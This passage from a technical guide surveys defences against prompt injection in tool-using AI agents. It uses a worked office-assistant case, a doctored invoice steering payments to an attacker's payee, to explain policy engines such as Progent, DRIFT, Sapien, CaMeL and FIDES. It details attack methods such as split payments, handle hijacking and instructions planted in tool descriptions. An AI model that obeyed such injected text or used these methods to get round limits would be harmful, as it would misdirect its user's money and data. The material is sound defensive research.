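This has mattered more since July, when the Model Context Protocol project deprecated Roots, the feature that told servers which folders to use. The project suggests passing folders as tool arguments, as resource addresses or in the server's configuration instead. If the folder stays the same, configuration is the best of these for least privilege because the model doesn't write the configuration.

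The same reasoning applies to any value the model doesn't need to choose. The host can remove such an argument from the tool definition the model sees and fill it in before forwarding the call. For example, it can take an email's sender from the user's login and a customer number from the account the user has open. The accounting server's developer could go further and replace `pay_invoice(payee_id, amount)` with a tool that takes only an invoice number and looks up the payee and amount in the company's records. If a clerk entered the Alder invoice correctly, the only payment the assistant could then make for it would be 180 dollars to payee 4471, whatever instructions the invoice contains.

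In an example from Jin and colleagues, a support agent can draft replies to customers and send them with a tool called `SendReply`. The policy allows the call only if its `confidence` argument is at least 0.9. The model supplies that value, so an attacker only needs to have it write 0.95, even though the researchers present the policy as separating the model's judgment from the host's authorization. A useful rule would test something the model cannot set, such as whether the recipient is the customer who opened the ticket.

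A limit on each call doesn't stop an attacker from repeating the call. An attacker who cannot take 4,800 dollars at once can ask for ten payments of 480 dollars, each below the 500-dollar limit. A daily limit of 600 dollars allows the first payment and refuses the other nine. But if the daily limit resets at midnight, the attacker can take 600 dollars just before midnight and another 600 just after, so the code should instead limit the total paid over the past 24 hours.

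The total also has to include calls that the host has approved but not yet made. In the loop that Jin and colleagues publish, the model can propose several calls at once, and the host updates the state only after deciding on each call and running the approved ones. If the model proposes two payments of 400 dollars at once, the host would compare both with the same old total and approve 800 dollars. The code should add each payment to the total on approval and subtract it if the payment fails. A user with two assistants has a similar problem if each host counts separately, so the accounting server or a shared database is a better place for the total.

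After a refusal, the agent should receive a message it can use. A refused payment might produce this result:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "Refused: payments above 500 dollars need the finance team. Tell the user, and do not split the payment."
  }],
  "isError": true
}
```

An uncompromised model can then report the problem instead of trying variations until it runs out of steps. Jin and colleagues likewise return every refusal to the model with an instruction not to attempt the same action another way. A model under an attacker's control may ignore the instruction and try 499 dollars next, so the policy has to be safe even if the attacker knows every limit in it.

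### Form and authority

Some of these constraints could go in the tool's schema. Since July, a tool's input schema may use any keyword of the current JSON Schema standard, including those for conditions such as "if the currency is yen, the amount must be a whole number". A developer could set a maximum of 500 for `amount`. The model reads the schema, so it would then be less likely to propose a larger amount by mistake.

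A schema checks only the form of the arguments. It will reject the amount `"180"` because the quotation marks make it text and the field needs a number. A policy can look up the caller's identity, the day's earlier payments and the current list of suppliers when the call arrives, but a schema has no access to them. A developer could copy the supplier list into the schema, but would have to update it with every new supplier, and the whole list would be in the model's context.

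The server's developer writes the schema, often for thousands of unknown customers, while the company whose money is at stake sets the policy. A 500-dollar limit that suits one company may be useless to another. A malicious or compromised server could also change the schema, and a host that relied on it would lose its limit.

The two checks work best in sequence. The host or server first confirms that the call has the right form, so the policy code doesn't need to check that `amount` is a number. The policy code then checks whether this caller may make this call now.

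### Handles in place of sessions

Some jobs take several calls that depend on one another. Suppose the accounting server lets the assistant collect payments in a batch and submit them together. Before July, the server could keep the unfinished batch in a session, which linked a client's requests through an identifier in a message header. The model never saw the identifier. Now the server returns a handle, a string that names the stored batch. The tool `create_batch` might return `batch_k82x`, and the model then passes that string to `add_payment(batch_id, payee_id, amount)` and `submit_batch(batch_id)`. The protocol treats the handle as ordinary text.

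*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal behind the change, gives mainly practical reasons for it. Session length varied between clients. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one open until the user closed the application, so server developers couldn't know when a stored shopping cart would disappear. A session also held only one cart or one browser, but cooperating agents might need to share a cart while browsing separately.

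The change also moved the identifier into the conversation, where injected text can reach it. Backslash Security, which sells security software, calls this attack handle hijacking. An attacker could trick the assistant into revealing `batch_k82x` and then use it from another account to add payments. Or the attacker could create a batch and plant its handle in an invoice, so that the assistant adds the company's payments to a batch the attacker can read.

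Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that such a handle is a valid credential for whoever has it, but this is true only if the server treats possession as proof of permission. The Model Context Protocol specification advises that a handle is "a name, not a capability", and that a server with authentication should check on every call whether the caller may use it. Alexander compares this to Google Docs, where a document's identifier appears in the address bar but knowing it doesn't grant access. With this check, the server refuses both an attacker who presents the company's handle and the assistant when it presents the attacker's handle.

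Alexander points out that the session manager in MCP's Python kit checked the session identifier but not whether the caller was the user who had created the session. Anyone with an account and a leaked identifier could take over the session. The same fix applies to handles, which leak more easily because they appear in chat logs and in instructions to other agents.

A server without authentication can't identify its callers, so it can only check that they have a valid handle. Alexander recommends that such servers generate handles with at least 128 bits of randomness and make them expire. His example, a version-4 UUID, has only 122 random bits, but that is still too many to guess. Randomness doesn't protect a handle once someone has read it in a chat log.

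All of this is advice, because the protocol has no concept of a handle and so cannot require servers to protect one. Akamai, which sells web security services, concludes that the revision leaves developers to build the security boundaries themselves. Few servers have to convert. Alexander had a language model classify a random sample of 1,000 open-source repositories, and only 2.5 percent stored application data by session. Many others already use identifiers that need the same protection, such as the customer numbers in Stripe's server or the issue numbers in Linear's. In the office example, the server should check that the user is allowed to read the invoice whose number the assistant supplies.

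An ownership check stops strangers from using a handle, but the assistant acts for the owner. If the user has one open batch for suppliers and another for salaries, injected text can make the assistant submit the wrong one, and the check will pass because the user owns both.

Rules on arguments also don't cover values that a call refers to by a handle. The call `submit_batch("batch_k82x")` contains no amount or payee, so a host that checks only arguments cannot apply the 500-dollar limit to it. The host has to apply its limits to each `add_payment` call or look up the batch's contents before it allows the submission.

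The Agentic AI Foundation describes a related design in which an agent calls `select_environment` and then `tail_logs(100)`. The second call does not include the environment, so no rule on its arguments can keep the agent away from a live system. The foundation recommends making the environment an ordinary argument so that the policy can check it on every call.

### The full policy for the office assistant

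The company now writes its rules. The assistant may pay suppliers on the vendor register, up to 500 dollars at a time and 600 dollars a day, and may send email only to colleagues. In Python, the policy could look like this:

```python
KNOWN_ARGS = {
    "read_inbox":  set(),
    "get_invoice": {"invoice_id"},
    "pay_invoice": {"payee_id", "amount"},
    "send_email":  {"to", "body"},
}

def decide(tool, args, state):
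    if tool not in KNOWN_ARGS or set(args) != KNOWN_ARGS[tool]:
        return DENY

    if tool in ("read_inbox", "get_invoice"):
        return ALLOW

    if tool == "pay_invoice":
        if (args["payee_id"] in state.vendor_register
                and 0 < args["amount"] <= 500
                and state.paid_last_24h + args["amount"] <= 600):
            return ALLOW

    if tool == "send_email":
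        if single_address(args["to"]) in state.staff_directory:
            return ALLOW

    return DENY
```

The function `single_address` converts the recipient to a standard form and returns nothing unless it finds exactly one address. The last line refuses every call that no rule has allowed. This policy never requires a person's approval, so it also works for tasks that run overnight. The code that calls `decide` adds each approved payment to the total before it checks the next call.

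The assistant completes the Alder task without trouble by reading the invoice, paying 180 dollars to payee 4471 and emailing Priya. The table shows what happens if an attacker steers the assistant instead. In each row, the assistant has made no other payments in the past 24 hours.

| Injected call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 4,800 dollars to payee 9020 | Refused | Above 500 dollars |
| Pay 480 dollars to payee 9020, ten times | First allowed, nine refused | Daily total of 600 dollars |
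| Pay 100 dollars to an unregistered payee | Refused | Not on the vendor register |
| Email the inbox to an outside address | Refused | Not in the staff directory |
| Email the inbox to Priya | Allowed | Priya is a colleague |
| Pay Alder 180 dollars twice | Both allowed | Total of 360 dollars |

The policy stops both demands in the doctored invoice. The vendor register doesn't help against payee 9020, because the attacker opened that account as a supplier months ago. Only the limits on amounts protect the company in that case, and an attacker who knows the limits can still take up to 600 dollars a day in payments that each look acceptable. That is a large improvement on unlimited payments when an attack may succeed only once before someone notices.

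The attacker can also use up the daily total of 600 dollars without stealing anything, by having the assistant pay several real suppliers early. The assistant will then refuse the user's own payments until the next day.

### One policy for every task

If the register lists 300 suppliers and the directory 80 colleagues, the policy permits payments to 299 suppliers and email to 79 colleagues unrelated to the Alder task. It also lets the assistant read the inbox. When the user only wants a summary of an invoice, the assistant can still spend 600 dollars. The administrator can't remove any of these permissions, because some other task will need them.

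The same policy is too narrow for other tasks. If the user has to pay a 900-dollar bill, the assistant refuses. The administrator can make the user pay it by hand or raise the limit to 1,000 dollars. The higher limit then applies to every later task, including those that involve no payment. Users complain about refusals but rarely about permissions they don't use, so the limits tend to rise over time.

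A company can reduce the problem by giving separate agents separate policies. One agent could read invoices and answer questions without any payment tool, while another could pay bills without access to the inbox. This works well when the jobs are stable and distinct, but less well for a general office assistant, whose main appeal is that users can ask it for anything.

Someone also has to keep the rules up to date. People who leave must be removed from the staff directory, and the vendor register is only as reliable as the process for adding suppliers, which in this example let the attacker in. If the accounting server's developer renames `pay_invoice`, the policy above blocks the new name until someone edits the policy, which is inconvenient but safe. A policy that only listed forbidden calls would allow the renamed tool without any limit.

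Writing fixed rules for a small set of tools with clear limits takes a modest amount of work and probably gives the best protection for the effort. The work grows with every server the company connects, since someone has to understand what each new tool's arguments can do. Even well-maintained rules can't be tailored to a single task, because they are written before the user makes a request.

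## Rules generated by a model for each task

The user's request supplies much of the detail that a fixed policy lacks. The Alder request names one supplier, one amount and one colleague, so a policy for that request alone could allow only those. Surapani and colleagues argue that an agent's consequential actions should stay within what a person delegated, and that the person should be able to trace and contest them afterwards. They find few documented deployments that reliably do all of this.

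Writing a policy by hand for every request is impractical, because it would often take longer than doing the task. Several research groups therefore have a language model write the rules. The model reads the request and the tool definitions and writes a task policy, which applies only to that request. The host discards the policy when the agent finishes. Ordinary code still checks each call, as it does with fixed rules.

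The Alder request doesn't include the supplier's payee number or Priya's address, but the host can look up both in the company's records and pass them to the model. The lookup has to be exact, or an attacker who registered under a similar name could end up in the policy. The model might then write:

```text
allow get_invoice
allow pay_invoice  when payee_id == "4471" and amount == 180
allow send_email   when to == "priya@company.example"
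```

The check refuses everything else, including `read_inbox`. The company's fixed rules let an attacker take 480 dollars through payee 9020, while this policy blocks any payment to that account. The policy still does not restrict the body of the email. The assistant can also pay Alder 180 dollars twice, because each rule checks a single call without counting earlier ones.

### How Progent builds and changes a policy

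Shi, He and colleagues (2025) describe Progent, a system that writes policies of this kind and revises them while the agent works. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. These conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern. Progent applies forbid rules before allow rules and refuses any call that no rule matches. By default, when it refuses a call, it sends the agent the reason and a reminder of the user's task. A rule can instead stop the agent or let the user decide.

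Some requests contain too little information for a complete policy. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy can allow only a search for that email. One task on the list is to post a summary of recent messages to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, which the agent could not do unless the policy changed.

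Progent therefore considers a policy update after each tool result:

1. A language model decides whether the last call might justify an update. It sees the request, the tools and the call, but not the result, so text planted in that result cannot affect this decision.
2. If an update seems necessary, a language model reads the result too and proposes a new policy.
3. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, compares the new policy with the old one.

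For this comparison, A(P) is the set of all calls that policy P allows. The new policy P′ falls into one of two classes:

narrowing: A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

expansion: A(P′) ⊈ A(P)

The solver checks each tool for arguments that the new policy would accept and the old one would refuse. If any exist, the update is an expansion and needs approval. Otherwise, it is a narrowing and takes effect immediately. The comparison does not use a language model.

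In the to-do example, adding the tools for reading messages and posting to Slack is an expansion. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, restricting posts to that name is a narrowing. One of the messages the agent then reads contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Forwarding it would require a rule for `send_email`, which is another expansion, so the approver can refuse it even if the policy model follows the instruction.

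An update can also add some permissions and remove others, as when the policy model replaces payee 4471 with payee 9020. The formal definition and algorithm from Shi and colleagues both classify this swap as an expansion, because payee 9020 is new, and an implementation has to follow them. Their overview instead describes an expansion as a "strictly larger" set of allowed calls and treats every other update as a narrowing. Under that wording, the swap would take effect automatically, because neither set contains the other.

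Under the formal rule, the solver classifies each update as a whole, so refusing an expansion also discards any restrictions in the same update. If a host refuses all expansions, an attacker could keep a broad permission in place by getting the policy model to add something forbidden to each proposed update.

### What monotonic confinement guarantees

Shi and colleagues call the resulting property monotonic confinement. Between approved expansions, the policies satisfy

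A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

so the set of allowed calls can shrink or stay the same, but never grow. This holds even if an attacker controls every word the policy model writes after the first policy. MCP's step-up authorization works the other way, since its set of scopes never shrinks.

The guarantee depends on the first policy. If that policy allows payments to any registered supplier, it already permits a payment to payee 9020. An update that restricts payments to payee 9020 alone narrows the policy, so Progent applies it without anyone's approval. The attacker gains no new permission, but the attacker's payment still succeeds and the user's own payment to Alder now fails.

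Monotonic confinement also doesn't protect a user who approves a bad expansion. A later section covers how well people judge expansion requests. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need only permitted calls, such as steering an agent towards one of several acceptable hotels, and attacks that change only what the agent tells the user.

A company can combine its fixed rules with Progent's task policies. Progent applies the fixed rules first and uses the task policy only for calls that they neither allow nor forbid. If a fixed rule allowed payments of up to 500 dollars to registered suppliers, Progent would allow such a payment to payee 9020 without checking the narrower task policy. To avoid this, the company should write its limits as prohibitions, such as "forbid payments above 500 dollars", and leave the permissions to the task policy.

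### Progent's test results

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has ten scenarios and five attack templates. OpenAI's GPT-4o served as both the agent and the policy model. The attack success rate fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

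Shi and colleagues report that Progent maintained the agent's task performance on both benchmarks. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a competing system, reports results for Progent with the smaller GPT-4o mini. Under attack, the agent completed 45.6 percent of AgentDojo tasks with Progent and 48.3 percent without it. With Progent, the attack success rate was 9.4 percent on AgentDojo and 15.8 percent on ASB, well above the rates Shi and colleagues reported.

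The main results don't test monotonic confinement, because the researchers had the system automatically approve every expansion of the policy to represent a careless user. The low attack success rate must therefore come from the first policy and the policy model's resistance to injected text.

The researchers also tried other approval settings on AgentDojo. With the first policy frozen, attack success was 2.5 percent, so most of the protection comes from the initial reading of the request. Approving every expansion lowered the rate to 1.0 percent, presumably because updates also tighten the rules. Refusing every expansion gave the lowest rate of the automatic settings, and human review reduced it to zero. For the human review, the researchers assumed a user with strong security awareness who would never allow payments without restricting the recipient, but few real users would be so consistent.

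Only 6 percent of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, but the figure counts updates rather than tasks, so it doesn't show how often tasks are interrupted. At that rate, an agent that made 20 updates in one task would ask for approval about once. The researchers had also written a general rule that allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools in every AgentDojo task, which reduces the need for expansions. A similar rule for the office assistant could keep `read_inbox` available while the assistant pays Alder.

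Shi and colleagues also planted text aimed at the policy model, such as an instruction to permit every tool. This raised the attack success rate only slightly, even with automatic approval. Changing the policy model affected the rate more, but it stayed below 5 percent with every model they tried.

Progent can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its MCP servers, so a company doesn't have to change the agent's code. The researchers moved AgentDojo's tools to MCP servers and tested three common agent programs, one of them protected by the proxy. Attacks succeeded around 1 percent of the time. The proxy can't check tools built into the agent itself, such as a coding agent's own command line.

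### Planning the calls in advance

Progent's rules apply to individual calls, so a rule that permits a payment also permits the assistant to make it again. A policy that covers the order of calls can prevent the duplicate payment to Alder.

DRIFT, Li and colleagues' system, starts with a planning model that reads only the user's request. The model writes the shortest sequence of tool calls that should complete the task, with a checklist of acceptable arguments for each call. For Alder, the sequence would be `get_invoice`, `pay_invoice` and `send_email`, and the checklist would contain the payee, the amount and Priya's address.

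Agents often have good reasons to depart from such a plan. DRIFT allows unplanned calls that only read data. If an unplanned call would change something or contact a third party, another model judges whether it fits the user's request. DRIFT adds the call to the plan if the model approves it and otherwise refers it to the user. A model called the isolator also checks tool results for instructions that conflict with the user's request, and ordinary code then masks them.

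Li and colleagues used AgentDojo, with GPT-4o mini as the agent, to measure the effect of adding each part. They treated every question to the user as a refusal.

| Protection | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.55% | 30.67% |
| Fixed plan and checklist | 43.22% | 2.14% |
| The same, with a model judging departures | 58.48% | 5.41% |
| The same, with the isolator | 57.29% | 1.35% |

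The fixed plan blocked most attacks but prevented the agent from completing almost a third of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Most of these failures were on longer tasks, since success fell sharply once a task needed three or more calls. Letting the agent depart from the plan recovered much of the lost utility, but attacks succeeded more than twice as often until the researchers added the isolator. The final result therefore depends partly on a model detecting hostile text. In the Alder case, the isolator might remove the paragraph about changed banks, but the checklist would have to catch a false payee number printed in the usual box.

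Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, put the sequence into the policy itself, and code alone decides whether a call fits it. A model writes the policy from the request and the tool documentation before the agent starts. In Sapien's language, where a dot means "then", the Alder policy could be:

```text
get_invoice
  . pay_invoice(payee_id="4471", amount=180)
  . send_email(to="priya@company.example")
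```

Once the assistant has paid Alder, the only call the policy still allows is the email, so the check refuses a second payment. The language also has symbols for alternatives, repetition and jobs whose steps may interleave, so a policy doesn't have to prescribe one exact sequence of calls. For conditions that code can't test, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document, a policy can ask a language model a yes-or-no question. If that model is misled, its answer can satisfy only that one condition, and the rest of the policy still applies.

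Some Sapien policies are incomplete at the start. For a request such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", the model leaves a gap in the policy and fills it after the agent has read the list. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated those instructions to the list, and that an attacker who can edit it could simply add a harmful task. This is reasonable for a list that the user asks the agent to follow. An invoice is different because the user has only asked the agent to pay it, and the policy model has to distinguish the two cases.

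When Sapien refuses a call, it returns the failed condition and its code to the agent rather than asking the user. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks, agents recovered from 84 percent of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 refusals were followed by an allowed call, because the blocked call was usually the one the task required and the agent had no other way to perform the action. In one case, the policy required "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, but the hotel's name in the database was "London Luxury".

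Tiffany and colleagues measured Sapien's security under assumptions close to the pessimistic threat model in the opening section. They assumed that every yes-or-no question to a model returned the answer the attacker wanted, then checked whether any sequence of permitted calls would achieve the attacker's goal. Across four recent models from Google and Anthropic, Sapien ruled out 93.2 to 95.2 percent of 949 attacks on AgentDojo. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, it ruled out 64.6 percent of Toolathlon's full set of 212 attacks. These figures aren't comparable with Progent's attack success rates, which also fall when the agent's model ignores an injection.

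About four fifths of the AgentDojo attacks that remained possible depended on meaning, usually the meaning of text the agent wrote. The researchers also found plain mistakes in policies. One policy specified which scheduled payment the agent could change but didn't restrict the new recipient, the kind of omission that would allow a payment to payee 9020.

Depending on the model, agents finished one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Sapien than without a policy. The delay was a bigger drawback, since writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds per task, while an agent without a policy needed only 12 to 62 seconds for the whole task.

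### Limiting data and preparing rules offline

A per-task limit can also apply to the information an agent holds. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentSandbox, in which a permanent agent keeps the user's profile and creates a temporary agent for each job. A filter gives the temporary agent only the data the job needs. The temporary agent communicates with outside services, and a fixed set of rules checks the messages it sends and receives. It exists only until the job ends. For the Alder task, it would receive the supplier's details and Priya's address but none of the user's other personal data, so an attacker who took it over could not extract that data.

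With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, attacks on AgentSandbox succeeded 4.34 percent of the time on average. When there was no attack, the agent completed 82.00 percent of tasks, compared with 83.81 percent for an unprotected agent. In the banking tests, attack success fell from 49.31 to 5.56 percent. Withholding data helps least with payments, since the temporary agent has to be able to pay someone, so AgentSandbox would still need a rule on who can be paid.

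*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) produces most of the rules before the task begins. A language model drafts general rules from tool specifications, examples of ordinary work and records of past attacks. A solver searches for cases in which the rules would violate a stated safety requirement, administrators review the result, and the rules then stay fixed. Only one layer, the set of tools and resources that the task needs, varies with the request.

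The general rules refer to a few facts about each call rather than to a specific payee such as 4471. These facts include whether the actual target matches the intended one and whether an argument came from untrusted text. Code works out some of them, and a language model supplies those that require interpreting text. The solver's proof covers the logic of the rules but not the accuracy of these facts. If the model wrongly records that payee 9020 came from the user, a verified rule may still allow the payment.

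The ActGov paper compares ActGov with Progent and DRIFT on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose tasks often require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. The table gives the results with the model DeepSeek-v4-pro.

| System | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
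| No defence | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| DRIFT | 79.6% | 6.3% | 30.0% | 3.9% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |

The columns for completed tasks cover runs without an attack. Progent and DRIFT lose far more utility when a task depends on what the agent finds while doing it. Progent's results also vary with the model. With GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo, the same researchers found that Progent cut the share of tasks completed from 65.3 to 38.8 percent, a much larger loss than Shi and colleagues or Li and colleagues report.

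ActGov had an advantage in this comparison because its rules came from half of each benchmark's pairs of tasks and attacks, and the researchers tested all the systems on the other half. With its rules from AgentDojo, ActGov completed only 10.0 percent of tasks on AgentDyn. A company would need many examples of its own work to get results like those in the table.

A much simpler task policy lists only the names of the tools that the request needs. In tests by Li and colleagues, such a filter cut attack success on AgentDojo from 30.7 to 7.6 percent. It also used fewer tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, than an agent without a defence, while DRIFT and Progent used about three times as many. Tiffany and colleagues found that a list of tool names ruled out 82.7 to 86.8 percent of AgentDojo attacks. The figure fell to 32.4 percent on Toolathlon, where they had designed attacks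 that use the same tools as the task, as the Alder attack does.

### Can a model write its own limits?

These systems use a language model to write the rules, even though they exist because language models can't be relied on to choose safe calls. This is a reasonable concern, but writing rules and choosing calls expose a model to different risks. If the policy model finishes the rules before the agent opens an invoice containing an attacker's text, that text can mislead the agent but can't affect the rules.

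Writing the policy first is therefore the best reply to this objection, provided that everything the policy model reads is trustworthy. Tiffany and colleagues give their policy model only the request and the tool documentation, and assume that tools behave as documented. In MCP, the server writes that documentation, so a dishonest server could put an instruction to the policy model in a tool description. The policy model would read it before any rules existed. The host should pass on only descriptions that an administrator has reviewed, and should detect when they change. An instruction could also reach the policy model through a stranger's email that a user pastes into a request.

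Even when isolated, a policy model may misinterpret the request or leave an argument unrestricted, as with the scheduled payment. Tiffany and colleagues argue that turning a request into a policy is a narrower job than carrying it out, with fewer chances to depart from the user's purpose. Their results partly support this. Imprecise policies accounted for only 1.8 percent of the attacks that remained possible on AgentDojo, but 16 percent on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks.

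The protection comes from having the policy written by a model that hasn't read the attacker's text. Using a separate model adds limited protection, because it could also be misled if it had read that text. In the main tests of Progent and Sapien, the same model wrote the policy and ran the agent, in separate calls. Adding another model as a judge can increase risk. In DRIFT's results, attack success rose from 2.14 to 5.41 percent when a model could approve departures from the plan. Having a different model write the policy might avoid repeating the agent's misunderstandings, but none of these papers isolates that effect.

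Allowing a policy only to narrow gives the strongest guarantee, because it doesn't depend on any model's judgment after the first policy. But it stops the agent whenever a legitimate task needs a permission that the first policy left out. The agent could complete the Alder task, because the request contains all the details, but not the to-do list from Alice's email.

Together, these measures make the arrangement much less circular. In a sensible design, the first policy would be written from trusted text, and later updates could only tighten it, except in rare cases where a person reviews an expansion. The company's fixed prohibitions would limit the damage from a bad first policy.

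### When the amount appears only on the invoice

The Alder policy was easy to write because the user stated the amount. A more natural request would be "pay this month's Alder invoice". The policy model can still specify the payee but not the exact amount, because it has to write the rule for `pay_invoice` before anyone has read the invoice.

With Progent, the first policy could allow a payment of any amount to payee 4471. After the assistant reads the invoice, the policy model can restrict the amount to 180 dollars, and this change takes effect automatically because it narrows the policy. But restricting the amount to 4,800 dollars also narrows the policy, so a policy model that relies on the doctored invoice could allow the wrong amount. The first policy could instead leave out `pay_invoice`. Adding it later would expand the policy, so a person would have to approve the payment. This protects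 the company only if that person knows how much Alder is owed.

Sapien can express the connection between the two calls in advance. Tiffany and colleagues use the request "Pay my Acme invoice" as an example, with a policy that fixes the supplier and checks the amount against the invoice data. Adapted to Alder, it could look like this:

```text
get_invoice@inv
  . pay_invoice(payee_id="4471",
                amount=PREDICATE(matches_invoice))
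  . send_email(to="priya@company.example")
```

```python
def matches_invoice(amount):
    return amount == total_due(inv.result)
```

The first line stores the invoice under the name `inv`. When the assistant proposes a payment, the code extracts the total from the stored invoice and compares it with the proposed amount. The attacker's paragraph can't change this rule, and if the printed total is still 180 dollars, the check rejects a payment of 4,800 dollars.

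But `get_invoice` returns text that someone outside the company wrote. If the attacker changes the printed total to 4,800 dollars, the proposed payment matches and the check allows it. The money would go to Alder, not to payee 9020, and a fixed 500-dollar limit on payments would stop it. A smaller change, from 180 to 480 dollars, would pass both checks. The accounting server could prevent this by returning a separate field with the amount a clerk entered, so that the policy can compare the payment with the company's own record. Sapien doesn't label data by its source, so the policy model has to choose the right field itself.

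## Rules based on where each argument came from

Suppose the assistant proposes to pay 480 dollars to payee 9020. The payment is correct if the user typed the payee number because the company has just bought something from that supplier, but it is theft if the number came from a doctored invoice. The tool and the arguments are the same in both cases, so a rule that checks only those must allow both payments or refuse both, and the company's fixed policy allows both.

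A policy can separate the two cases if the host records whether each value came from the user, a trusted register or untrusted content. The rule for payments can then require that the payee number come from the register entry for the supplier the user named.

### How labels pass from one value to the next

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply a technique from the 1970s to agents. The host attaches a label to every value. The simplest labels are trusted (T) and untrusted (U), and when code or a model combines several values, the result takes the most restrictive label among them:

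label(result) = label(x₁) ⊔ label(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)

Here T ⊔ T = T, but T ⊔ U = U, so one untrusted input taints the whole result.

Labels can also protect secrets by listing who may read a value. If the user and Priya may read an invoice, and Priya and the finance manager may read a contract, only Priya may read a summary of both.

Labeling starts with the tools' results. For example, a wrapper around `get_invoice` could mark the invoice number as trusted and the text as untrusted. A tool's result also inherits the labels of its arguments. Suppose the accounting server offers `find_supplier(name)`, an exact lookup in the vendor register. The record it returns is trusted if the name comes from the user's request. But if the name comes from the invoice text, the record is untrusted even though the register is reliable, because the attacker chose which record to fetch.

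Any part of a language model's input can affect its answer, so cautious systems give the answer the combined label of everything the model read. *SPA* (2026) uses a version of this rule, so a model cannot turn untrusted text into a trusted value by rewording it.

### CaMeL: a plan made before the agent reads anything

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) uses two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary code that runs a program line by line. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) describes how CaMeL works and then extends it. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay invoice 310 from Alder Supplies and email Priya a confirmation, but doesn't state the amount.

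1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no tool results, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. The interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls. It stores each result in a variable, with tags for the value's sources and permitted readers.
3. If the plan needs a fact from free text, the interpreter sends the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. That model returns a value of a set type, such as a number, and the interpreter tags it as well.
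4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a Python function that examines the arguments and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

The plan might be:

```python
supplier = find_supplier("Alder Supplies")
invoice  = get_invoice("310")
amount   = query_ai_assistant(f"Find the total due: {invoice}", float)
pay_invoice(supplier.payee_id, amount)
send_email("priya@company.example", "I have paid Alder's invoice.")
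```

The paragraph about changed banks reaches only the quarantined model, whose answer has to be a number. The attacker can change the amount, but can't add a call, redirect the email or get the assistant to read the inbox.

Separating the models doesn't protect a value that the plan itself takes from untrusted text. The privileged model could have written a plan that extracts the payee number from the invoice, and the attacker could then supply 9020. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case, in which a plan takes an email address from an untrusted message. The planted text cannot alter the subject or body of the agent's email, but the address stays untrusted, and a policy has to decide whether to accept it. For payments, a simplified policy could be:

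```python
def check_payment(args):
    if args["payee_id"].sources <= {"user", "vendor_register"}:
        return Allowed()
    return Denied("The payee number came from another source.")
```

The set of allowed sources includes the user because the user's request supplied the name for the lookup. A number from the invoice comes from outside that set, so the policy rejects it.

CaMeL normally finds such a problem only when the plan reaches the payment. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension examines the plan before any tool runs. If it finds a path on which a forbidden value reaches a tool, it sends that path back to the privileged model for repair. This works for 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies they tried to reproduce. The other six depend on facts known only at run time, such as who can read a shared file.

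According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo. Tallam and Miller report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) that it completed 67 percent of the benchmark's tasks. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran it without attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, it completed only 49 of 97 tasks. In 22 of the others, the policies allowed the plan but it didn't do what the user wanted, which a stronger model might fix. In at least 17, the policies blocked the plan, and a stronger model would help only if it could find a plan they allowed.

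Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, say the second model effectively doubles the number of model calls and a task involving ten emails could take over ten seconds. They based these estimates on typical response times for GPT-4 and did not time CaMeL itself.

### FIDES: hiding untrusted text from the agent

An agent following a plan written in advance can't easily adapt when it learns something new. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary loop in which a model chooses each call after seeing the last result. It labels the whole conversation and tries to keep the label at "trusted".

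When a tool returns a field with a more restrictive label than the conversation, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. For the Alder invoice, the model might see the invoice number and `#get_invoice_0.text`. It can then do three things with the variable:

- pass it to another tool without reading it
- have a quarantined model extract something from it, which produces another variable
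- inspect it, which puts the text in the conversation and makes the model's later calls untrusted

In its strict form, the policy allows a consequential call only if the model chose it in a trusted conversation and every argument is trusted. An administrator can relax this for particular arguments. For example, an email rule could require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted body.

Costa and colleagues also attach a type to each label. A yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email carries only one bit of information, too little to contain an instruction, so a policy could let the agent see the answer and still act. They left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it.

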